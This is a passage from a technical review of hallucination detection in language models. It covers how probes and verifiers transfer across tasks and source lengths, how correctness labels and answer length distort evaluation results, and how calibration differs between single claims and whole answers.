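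More recent results are weaker. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a variant of Lookback Lens lost 0.15 AUROC when moved between the six sources of the HaluBench benchmark, ending at 0.51. Two other detectors, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, lost at most 0.01 in the same test.

### Probes trained on source-based writing

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 13B for three tasks. The model summarised CNN/DailyMail articles, wrote conversational replies based on one supplied sentence, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked hallucinations in each output, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it. The probe learns which tokens of the response to weight most, takes a weighted average of their hidden states, and estimates whether the response contains any hallucination. An ensemble combines such probes from all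 layers.

The next table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for whole responses. F1 depends heavily on the base rate, so the table includes a coin flip whose bias CH-Wang and colleagues tuned for the best F1. The token-probability column is an untrained baseline that uses the average log-probability of the tokens.

| Tested on | Tuned coin | Token probability | Trained on summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants | Trained on both other tasks |
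|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes generalise poorly from one task to another. This is clearly true for the dialogue and restaurant tasks, where the transferred probes did little or no better than a coin flip. But on summaries they came within 0.05 of the probe trained on summaries, even though one was trained only on single-sentence sources. The gap is small partly because the probe trained on summaries was not very good itself. Across all three tasks, no transferred probe beat token probability by more than 0.04.

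The F1 of 0.06 means the summary-trained probe flagged almost no restaurant descriptions. If at least half of its flags were right, it caught about 3% of the hallucinated descriptions. This could be because the scores shifted without changing how the descriptions ranked. About 28% of the summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions, but this difference is too small to explain such a low F1.

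### Natural and artificial errors

Labelled errors are easier to get if someone creates them deliberately. For summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing collection in which people had edited human-written summaries to make them wrong. For the other two tasks, they kept the human-written response and changed the source, for example by replacing one of the restaurant's attributes. They then trained and tested the ensemble on every combination of natural and artificial errors.

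| Task | Natural to natural | Artificial to natural | Natural to artificial | Artificial to artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Half the artificial examples are wrong, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. Probes trained and tested on artificial errors score very well, but when tested on natural errors, the restaurant probe did no better than a coin flip. A study that used only artificial errors would therefore have greatly overestimated how well its detector works on natural ones. For summaries, the artificial training set was smaller than the natural one, which puts the probe trained on it at a disadvantage.

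The restaurant result in the other direction is encouraging. A probe trained on the model's natural errors reached 0.94 on test examples whose responses all had the same origin, with only the source altered in the wrong ones. The style of the response couldn't have distinguished right from wrong examples, so the probe must have detected whether the response agreed with the source. On summaries, where people had edited the response, the same kind of probe caught only about a tenth of the errors. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the two sets of annotation instructions may have differed.

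### Training without a source

Those three tasks all put a source in the prompt, so moving between them doesn't test transfer from facts recalled from memory. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) comes closer to testing this. An "observer", a model that did not write the response, reads the source, the question and the response. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, averaged over the response's tokens. This setup makes the probe a verifier, although it works like the probes in earlier sections.

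They trained one version of the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, with human labels and the sources in the prompt. They trained another on question-answering data without sources, where answers were labelled by word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives each version's AUROC on other RAGTruth responses. The probe in the middle row uses all dimensions of the hidden state, as the source-free version does. The probe in the last row uses only 512 combined dimensions, which reduces overfitting.

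| Training data | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without a source | 0.642 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.706 |
| RAGTruth, all dimensions | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| RAGTruth, 512 dimensions | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

The source-free versions had 100,000 examples for Llama and 428,619 for the Qwen models, but they scored 0.08 to 0.21 below the middle row. Two of the four did no better than response length alone, which has an AUROC of 0.664 on this test set. The missing source is unlikely to be the only cause, because the labels, the layer and the numerical precision of the observer also differed, and the training answers were probably much shorter than RAGTruth's responses.

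With matching training data, the probe's probabilities were fairly accurate across the whole test set (ECE between 0.073 and 0.088), though the ECE reached 0.121 on single tasks. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best probe's F1 was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 for the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses. Some of that drop would occur even with perfect calibration, because F1 tends to fall as the base rate falls.

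Without further training, the RAGTruth probes also worked on HaluEval, a benchmark of questions, dialogues and summaries. Their AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943 on questions but only between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

### Removing the source

A detector may not need the source to score well on HaluEval's questions. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a verifier on 21,000 HaluEval examples with their sources, then tested it with and without the sources. Removing them lowered its F1 on summaries from 0.96 to 0.73, not far above the 0.67 that flagging every example would give on balanced data. F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.79 on dialogue and only from 0.97 to 0.96 on questions.

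Chundru and Biswas take the overall drop as confirmation that the verifier compares the response with the source. This is reasonable for summaries, but some of the drop could be due to the unfamiliar format, since the verifier had never seen an example without a source. A verifier trained without sources might do better than 0.73. The result for questions is easier to interpret. Performance hardly fell even in this unfamiliar format, so nearly all the information that separates right from wrong answers in that task is in the question and the answer.

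Chundru and Biswas suspect that the wrong answers in HaluEval contain implausible names and numbers. Chuang and colleagues decided not to use HaluEval because a detector could learn to recognise who wrote each response. ChatGPT wrote the wrong responses on request, while the right ones came from human-annotated data. The RAGTruth probes were not trained on HaluEval, so they couldn't have learned this shortcut there, but they may still respond to implausible content. Their high scores on HaluEval's questions are therefore weak evidence that they use the passage.

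On 106 pairs of biomedical claims and evidence, the verifier's AUROC was 0.515, close to chance, compared with 0.977 on HaluEval. It labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinated, and a new threshold wouldn't help because its scores barely separated hallucinated claims from supported ones.

Questions that a model can answer from memory are also a problem for detectors that deliberately remove the source. The method in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) measures how much removing the passage affects an answer, on the assumption that a supported answer depends on the passage. Removing the passage has little effect on a well-known fact, even if the model read it correctly from the passage. Of three benchmarks, the method did worst on the one with many such questions, which also had the longest sources. The truth probes of Bao and colleagues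 face a related ambiguity on questions about true passages.

### Longer sources

Most of the direct evidence on input length concerns verifiers. In an early example, *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier with 440 million parameters and tested it on questions about full-length legal contracts. Its performance was 13% lower on contracts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than on shorter ones, and 32% lower on contracts above 16,000 tokens. The performance of the systems based on GPT-3.5 fell by 100% above 16,000 tokens, but only because the text no longer fitted in the model's context window.

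Luna splits a long source into windows and checks each token of the answer against every window. It keeps the highest support each token gets from any window, then scores the answer by its least supported token. Luna can therefore combine evidence from different pages, but a wrong token is more likely to appear supported when there are more windows. If each 400-token window wrongly supports a given false token 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of false support is about 5% for a source of 2,000 tokens and 33% for one of 16,000.

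The 32% loss is very uncertain because only 78 of the test contracts were that long. About 6% of the answers in Luna's legal data contained a hallucination, so at that rate the result would depend on about five hallucinated answers.

*LongNovel* (2026) is larger and has equal numbers of right and wrong examples. Verifiers judge summaries of passages of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from novels. Some wrong summaries contain natural errors by language models, and others contain errors inserted on purpose. The table gives the balanced accuracy for some of the tested models.

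| Verifier | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Qwen 3 8B, prompted | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
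| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.715 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.310 |

Most models fit the downward trend the paper describes, but DeepSeek V4 Flash got better with length. The changes for single models are also imprecise because each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries. Claude's 95% confidence interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 0.58 to 0.76, which just includes its result at 16,000 tokens. Llama often failed to give a valid verdict, for instance by writing a new summary, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake, so its scores below 0.5 don't mean that it reversed right and wrong.

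The fine-tuned Qwen model is the most relevant case for transfer. It was trained on sources of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, yet it did just as well at 64,000 and almost as well at 100,000. A trained verifier can evidently work on sources about three times as long as the longest in its training data, at least when the task and the kinds of error stay the same. This change in length is a much smaller shift than going from trivia questions to news summaries.

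In LongNovel, the target length of the reference summaries rises with the length of the source, from 900 words to 1,500, so the effect of input length isn't completely isolated. At the longer settings, a verifier probably has more claims to check as well as more text to check them against.

Older verifiers struggle even with much shorter sources. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) tested several on summaries of book chapters that average 5,101 tokens. When AlignScore, the model used to produce ProbeDrift's labels, flagged a summary, it was right 50% of the time. Flagging summaries at random would have done about as well, since 52% of them were wrong. This result doesn't invalidate ProbeDrift's labels, because ProbeDrift compares outputs with short references. A system that split summaries into claims and checked each one had a balanced accuracy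 of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for asking GPT-4o mini about the whole summary.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with long sources, and tests five detectors on it. These include verifiers and an uncertainty estimator, SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between sampled answers. All five did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, with F1 between 0.09 and 0.23 lower than on short sources. Part of this drop could come from different base rates rather than worse ranking, because F1 depends on both.

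The same study tested ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal signals to estimate how much an answer relies on the source and how much on the model's own knowledge. With Llama 2 7B, its F1 was 0.630 on RAGTruth and 0.535 on TRIVIA+. It could not score 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses because their sources were too long.

These comparisons by source length use F1, balanced accuracy or relative performance, none of which measures calibration. Rathmayr and colleagues report calibration, but their longest test input is only about 2,700 tokens.

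## How correctness labels and answer length distort transfer results

Every AUROC and PRR in these studies compares an estimator's scores with labels, and most of the labels come from an automatic correctness function because human checking is slow. If the function makes more mistakes on summaries than on short answers, a probe can seem to stop working when only the labels got worse. A function that is biased against long answers can also make a useless estimator look good.

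### One wrong detail, three marks

ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the output and in a reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the output $m$ and the reference $n$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The other two functions are AlignScore, which ProbeDrift uses for its labels, and a language-model judge, which returns a verdict based on the question, the reference and the output.

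In an invented example, the reference summary is "A ferry carrying 240 passengers ran aground off the coast of Norway on Tuesday, and rescuers took everyone ashore by evening." One model copies this but replaces "Norway" with "Sweden". Another rewords it correctly as "Rescuers evacuated all 240 people after a ship hit rocks near Norway." Two other models are asked where the ferry ran aground, and the reference answer is "Norway". The ROUGE-L values below are calculated from the formula, while the last two columns show what AlignScore and a judge should return if they work well.

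| Output | Right? | ROUGE-L | AlignScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sweden" | No | 0 | Low | Wrong |
| "It ran aground off the coast of Norway" | Yes | 0.22 | High | Right |
| The summary with "Sweden" | No | 0.95 | Low, if the model notices the country | Wrong, or partial credit |
| The reworded summary | Yes | 0.12 | High | Right |

All three functions label the short wrong answer incorrect, but their scores for the summary with the same mistake can differ by almost the whole scale. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, the wrong summary is labelled correct and the correct one incorrect. If a function averages sentence scores, a longer summary with one false sentence in four can still score up to 0.75, while a strict judge would reject the whole text.

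### The same probe under different labels

Stacey and colleagues also scored ProbeDrift's middle-layer probe with a judge, GPT-5, which could give partial credit. On long outputs, the probe's leave-one-out PRR was 9% of its in-distribution PRR under AlignScore and 42% under the judge. The probe's training labels came from AlignScore in both cases. On short answers, the figures were 73% under AlignScore and 81% under the judge.

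The absolute change on long outputs is from 0.03 to 0.14, and it varies across datasets. Each cell gives the PRR on Llama 3.1 8B under AlignScore, then under the judge.

| Test dataset | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.29 |
| PubMedQA | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.04 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.06 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.24 / 0.25 | −0.03 / −0.07 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

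Most of the leave-one-out improvement comes from PubMedQA, where the judge's labels made the result in the last column worse. The CNN/DailyMail result hardly changed. The most interesting result for transfer to summaries is on XSum, where training only on question answering gives 0.29, about three quarters of the in-distribution value, compared with a little over a third under AlignScore. The labels may therefore partly explain the failure on XSum, but the failure on CNN/DailyMail appears with both sets of labels.

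Stacey and colleagues then also changed the training labels, but only on the smaller version of ProbeDrift, where PubMedQA is the only dataset with long answers.

| Training labels | Test labels | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
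| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A probe trained on the judge's labels and tested with AlignScore is near chance even in-distribution, so a change of data cannot explain the result. Tested with the judge, the same probe has a PRR of 0.69 and keeps 45% of it in the leave-one-out test and 67% after training on summaries. An evaluator who saw only the third row would conclude that the probe had learned nothing.

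The judge-trained probe had an in-distribution PRR of −0.35 when scored with ROUGE-L, so it tended to rank lower-scoring answers above higher-scoring ones. The bare "yes" and "no" answers in PubMedQA could explain this. A one-word answer can't score above about 0.05 on ROUGE-L against a 37-word reference, but a judge may give it full credit if it is right. A probe that learned to assign low uncertainty to such answers would then look worse than random under ROUGE-L.

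The judge-and-judge row may not be the true result, because GPT-5 supplied both sets of labels and a probe can learn patterns in the judge's labelling along with the truth. Judge labels didn't help in the leave-one-out test, where the two training signals gave 0.32 and 0.31. None of the test sets in the matched comparison contains summaries.

### Which labels agree with people

ProbeDrift compared each correctness function's preferences with those of one of its researchers, who judged 50 pairs of outputs each from SciQ, TriviaQA and XSum by hand. The check left out pairs without a clear preference. Somers' D measures the agreement, and is 1 when a function always agrees with the researcher and 0 when it does no better than chance. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both short datasets but only 0.32 on XSum, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56. Without ties, 0.32 means that AlignScore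 and the researcher preferred the same summary in 66% of pairs. The judge reached 0.52 on XSum, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the two functions. The check did not include PubMedQA, where the choice of labels mattered most.

Srey and colleagues also had a person check the labels on 100 short answers by Qwen 3 8B from each of three datasets. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

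| Labels | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

AlignScore's kappa of 0.22 on SciQ may be compatible with the 0.84 from ProbeDrift's pairs, because kappa here depends on a cut-off of 0.5, whereas the pairs test only the order of the scores. AlignScore may rank SciQ answers sensibly and still put many right ones below 0.5. The answers also came from different models and prompts. If the cut-off is the problem, it harms an AUROC more than a PRR, which doesn't need a cut-off.

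Srey and colleagues then trained probes on each kind of label, keeping the test labels fixed. Probes trained on judge labels had the highest AUROC across many kinds of probe input. The test labels apparently came from the judge too, which gives these probes an advantage, though the kappa values suggest that much of the improvement is real. The comparison covered only short answers.

A judge can also fail by accepting every claim. When Srey and colleagues checked 104 claims from texts about books, the Gemini judge had marked all of them as true, so its kappa was 0. They used GPT-5.4 Mini for the long answers instead. Raw agreement can still be high when a judge fails this way, because a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time if 90% of the claims are true.

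### When the estimator and the labels share a bias

Wrong labels favour one estimator over another only in some cases, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) identify in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

Their argument starts from the fact that an evaluator measures AUROC against the correctness function's labels, not against the truth. Let $a$ be the share of "right" labels that are right, and $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are wrong. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, their formula simplifies to

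$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, two estimators with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 appear to have AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.675, so both are underrated but their ranking is unchanged.

Now suppose that the labelling mistakes are related to the scores. A model writes 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each are right. A correctness function labels the short answers perfectly but marks every long one as wrong. An estimator that only counts words has a true AUROC of 0.5, but it gets 0.83 against these labels because two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are long and none of those labelled right are. A useful estimator that ignores length falls from a true AUROC of 0.8 to 0.70, so the word counter appears to be the better error detector.

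If the function favours long answers, the same word counter looks worse than it is. Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference.

To see whether this happens in practice, they tested eight estimators with seven correctness functions on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question in one complete sentence. Several estimators, including sequence probability, correlated with answer length, and ROUGE-L favoured shorter answers. The length-only baselines were competitive under the functions based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under AlignScore and the judge. The ranking of the real estimators also changed with the correctness function. Sequence probability, perplexity and the trained probes moved the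 most.

Santilli and colleagues also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. AlignScore and the judge agreed best with the annotators, and AlignScore showed no dependence on length. AlignScore did better here than in Srey and colleagues' study, perhaps because the answers here were full sentences rather than bare phrases. Santilli and colleagues did not test summarisation, but they expect similar problems there.

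Bias in the correctness labels can make a probe seem to transfer or seem to fail. If a probe trained on wordy trivia answers with ROUGE-L labels learns that long answers are "wrong", it will seem to transfer to another set of trivia questions with the same labels. On PubMedQA, where very short answers get the low marks, it will seem to fail, or even to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. Neither result would be good evidence of whether the probe can detect errors.

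### How far length alone gets

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how well answer length works as a detector. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without being given a passage. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no solved examples. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ.

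| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

When ROUGE-L labels correctness, counting words beats every other detector in the table on both models. When the judge labels correctness, semantic entropy is clearly better than length. Length still has some predictive value, since an AUROC of 0.64 means that wrong answers tend to be longer.

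The claim that answer length rivals elaborate detectors has more support when the prompt contains five solved examples. In that setting, with judge labels, the variation in length across ten samples had an AUROC of 0.751 on Llama, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. On Mistral, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy.

When Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, the judge marked 39.0% of its answers correct and ROUGE-L marked 7.8% correct. ROUGE-L must therefore have rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. On these data, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower number, but relative to 0.852 the drop is 31%.

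They also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Their human check is harder to interpret. An appendix describes the 200 answers as cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, yet the results list a hallucination recall of 0.957 for both. They can't both have that recall if they disagree on every answer, because only one of them would flag each hallucination. The random samples of Srey and colleagues are better evidence that judges label short answers more accurately.

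### Checks for a transfer test

The easiest check is to report the AUROC or PRR of output length alone, in both directions, beside the estimator's. If the estimator is clearly better, it must be using more than length. If the two are close, the evaluator has no evidence that the estimator adds anything. In *U-Space* (2026), length had an AUROC of 0.686 over four question sets, while a supervised detector had 0.688. Even when the estimator is better, this check does not show how much of its result comes from length.

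To control for length, the evaluator can compute the results within bands of similar length. Length then hardly varies within a band, so it can't explain a good ranking. In the example with 50 short and 50 long answers, the word counter's AUROC drops to 0.5 in the short band. AUROC is undefined in the long band because every answer there is labelled "wrong", which exposes the faulty labels. After *U-Space* controlled for length, the AUROC of length fell to 0.524, and several established estimators also scored lower. The overall result is still worth reporting, because length can be a real sign of errors.

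Length bands need enough outputs to be useful. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter of its outputs by length. In the longest tenth, which had only 31 outputs, the AUROC was 0.865 with an uncertainty of 0.080. Where bands would be too small, an evaluator can compute the correlation between score and length after removing the effect of correctness from both. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score on Llama. The correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA, so some dependence on length remained there. This check uses the correctness labels, so errors in the labels affect it too.

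Matching answers by length doesn't make their errors realistic. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) matched right and wrong answers by word count on HotpotQA and SQuAD, so length alone performed near chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. Perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91, but the errors in the wrong answers had been inserted by a model on request. On 875 human-labelled RAGTruth answers, perplexity's AUROC averaged only 0.58.

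Scoring the same outputs with two correctness functions tests whether a conclusion depends on the quirks of one, but only if the functions can make different mistakes. Stacey and colleagues found that AlignScore, ROUGE-L and exact match gave very similar results on short answers, so agreement among those three is weaker support than it seems. Agnimo and colleagues compared two language-model judges and found that the ranking of estimators stayed the same even where one judge flagged fewer errors. One judge's strictness therefore probably didn't decide the ranking, but the two judges could share a weakness. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the estimator. If two functions disagree, as they do on PubMedQA, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

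That takes a sample labelled by people, which can also uncover mistakes that both functions share. The sample should come from the new task and include long and short outputs. As well as measuring overall agreement, the evaluator should check whether the function is wrong more often on outputs that the estimator rates as uncertain, because Santilli and colleagues' formula for harmless errors does not apply in that case. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If 100 summaries contain ten wrong ones and the function catches eight, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

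## Calibration of single claims, whole answers and whole documents

UHead and the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues score one claim or one name at a time, but a reader often has to decide whether to trust a whole answer. Take an answer that makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The claim scores can be perfectly accurate, and almost two thirds of such answers will still contain an error.

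### How errors group within an answer

Multiplying the claim probabilities works only if the claims are independent. In general, each factor has to be the probability that a claim is true given that all the earlier ones are:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ true}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \text{ true} \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1} \text{ true})$$

A claim-level estimator normally doesn't provide these conditional probabilities. The next table shows how much they matter, using three invented collections of 20-claim answers. An estimator that assigns every claim a probability of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated at the claim level on all three.

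| How the false claims are spread | True claims | False claims per answer, on average | Answers without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every answer | 95% | 1 | 0% |
| Independently | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| Ten in every tenth answer, none in the rest | 95% | 1 | 90% |

Without information about dependence, we can conclude from the claim scores only that the probability of an error-free answer lies between 0 and 0.95. The average number of false claims is easier to calculate, because it is the sum of the claims' error probabilities whether or not the claims are independent. A developer can therefore use calibrated claim scores to estimate how many errors a checker will find, but not how many answers need no correction.

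Calibration of whole answers doesn't guarantee calibration of claims either. In the second collection, an estimator could give every answer a 0.36 chance of being error-free and be calibrated for whole answers without any information about which claims are false.

Errors in real outputs often cluster. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured this on tasks with only one right output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. A program can mark every element of these outputs without a judge. Across more than 50 language models, when 15% of the earlier elements were wrong, later elements were right only about half the time.

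Some of this association may come from difficulty, since a hard problem produces errors throughout. The marking program may add to it, because it compares elements by position, so one skipped element can make all the later ones count as wrong. The team therefore also altered earlier elements in the DNA task, where the correct letter depends only on the input. Corrupting correct elements made the next one less likely to be correct, and repairing wrong elements made it more likely to be correct, though the effect was smaller.

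If errors cluster like this in factual text, the share of answers without errors will be higher than the product of the claim probabilities. The size of the difference is unclear, because a wrong entry in a matrix is a different kind of mistake from a wrong date in a biography.

### Two meanings of confidence in an answer

A confidence of 0.95 in a long answer can mean that the answer is 95% likely to be entirely right, or that 95% of it is right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out this ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* and propose giving a probability for each level of correctness. In the independent example, the probability is 36% that the answer has no false claims, 38% that it has one, 19% that it has two, and 8% that it has three or more. Both 0.36, the probability that the whole answer is right, and 0.95, the expected share of claims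 that are right, are correct summaries of this distribution.

They tested two ways to get such a distribution and averaged the results over five language models. One has the model rate its own answer repeatedly, and the other measures how similar the answer is to other samples. Their calibration measure computes ECE for each correctness level and weights the levels by how often they occur. On ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, the error was 0.183 for similarity and 0.290 for self-ratings. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, self-ratings had the lower error, at 0.152 compared with 0.645 for similarity.

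A method chosen for its calibration on questions would therefore have done very badly on summaries, possibly because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. The self-ratings also had an advantage in both tests, because their prompt closely resembled the one GPT-4 used to produce the correctness labels. Even so, they correlated only weakly with summary quality (0.19).

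### Claims and answers compared directly

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured calibration for both single claims and whole responses, using the same outputs. Seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families wrote biographies, answered LongFact questions, and described entities from WildHallu, a collection based on users' conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the responses into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The outputs were long, but the prompts were short and contained no source document.

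The confidence in an answer was the average confidence of its claims, and the answer's label was the share of its claims that were true. The study therefore tests the second meaning of answer confidence, not the probability that the whole answer is right. The table shows some of the results, with the ECE for claims first in each cell and the ECE for answers second.

| Source of the confidence | Language model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
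|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 other samples that support the claim | Llama 3 8B | 0.100 / 0.056 | 0.085 / 0.030 | 0.111 / 0.078 |
| Share of 20 other samples that support the claim | Mistral 7B | 0.137 / 0.085 | 0.084 / 0.025 | 0.127 / 0.103 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the claim in context | Llama 3 8B | 0.355 / 0.340 | 0.119 / 0.056 | 0.125 / 0.095 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the claim in context | Mistral 7B | 0.248 / 0.083 | 0.157 / 0.041 | 0.206 / 0.061 |
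| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | Llama 3 8B | 0.268 / 0.257 | 0.035 / 0.029 | 0.053 / 0.036 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | Qwen2 7B | 0.415 / 0.407 | 0.035 / 0.044 | 0.082 / 0.091 |

The paper concludes that models can look well calibrated on answers and still be poorly calibrated on claims. Mistral's "True" probabilities are a clear example. In the full results for the smallest model of each family, the claim-level error was higher than the answer-level error in 41 of 45 comparisons.

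Much of this pattern follows from averaging. Suppose half the claims in every answer get a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, but 70% of each half are true. The ECE for claims is 0.2. Each answer has an average confidence of 0.7 and about 70% true claims, so the ECE for answers is close to zero. When a model is too confident about nearly everything, few underconfident claims offset the overconfident ones, which would explain why Qwen's ratings on biographies were almost as bad for answers as for claims.

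A score can also lose its calibration when only the subject changes. Llama's ratings of atomic claims had an ECE of 0.035 on LongFact but 0.268 on biographies. A changed base rate is a likely cause, since fewer than half of Llama's biography claims were true and the share on LongFact was probably much higher. The calibration of agreement between samples changed less, with an ECE of 0.085 on LongFact and 0.100 on biographies.

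Scoring whole sentences instead of single claims can also make calibration look worse. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports how well stated confidence was calibrated on biographies by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The ECE was between 0.09 and 0.23 for claims and between 0.28 and 0.48 for sentences, more than doubling for every model. This is probably because one false claim makes a whole sentence false, and the models' stated confidence doesn't fall enough to account for that.

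Fitting a calibration curve directly to claim scores can reduce calibration error. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for six models. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method had an ECE of only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.765 for a simple whole-answer score. On TruthfulQA, the method's ECE was 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues argue that claim scores help most in long answers that mix right and wrong statements, but their two question sets hardly test this because the answers are mostly short.

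### Long reasoning with one final answer

The models in *Atomic Calibration* are now old. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test, in which 12 models from 2024 and 2025 gave 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

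One study compared four sources of confidence on the same responses. The first was the product of token confidences, adjusted for differences in wording. It fell towards zero whether or not the response was right, as the probability used in MSP does on long outputs. In contrast, most models nearly always stated high confidence when asked for it. The probability a model gave to "True" when judging its own answer was also often close to 1.

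Only the fourth source, agreement between the final answers of ten samples, gave confidences that followed accuracy across models and datasets. This supports the 2024 result, in which agreement between samples was usually the best-calibrated source. However, Müller and colleagues mainly summarise their results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A method whose confidences were all 0.2 too high would still have a perfect correlation, so their calibration curves, which also favour agreement, are better evidence.

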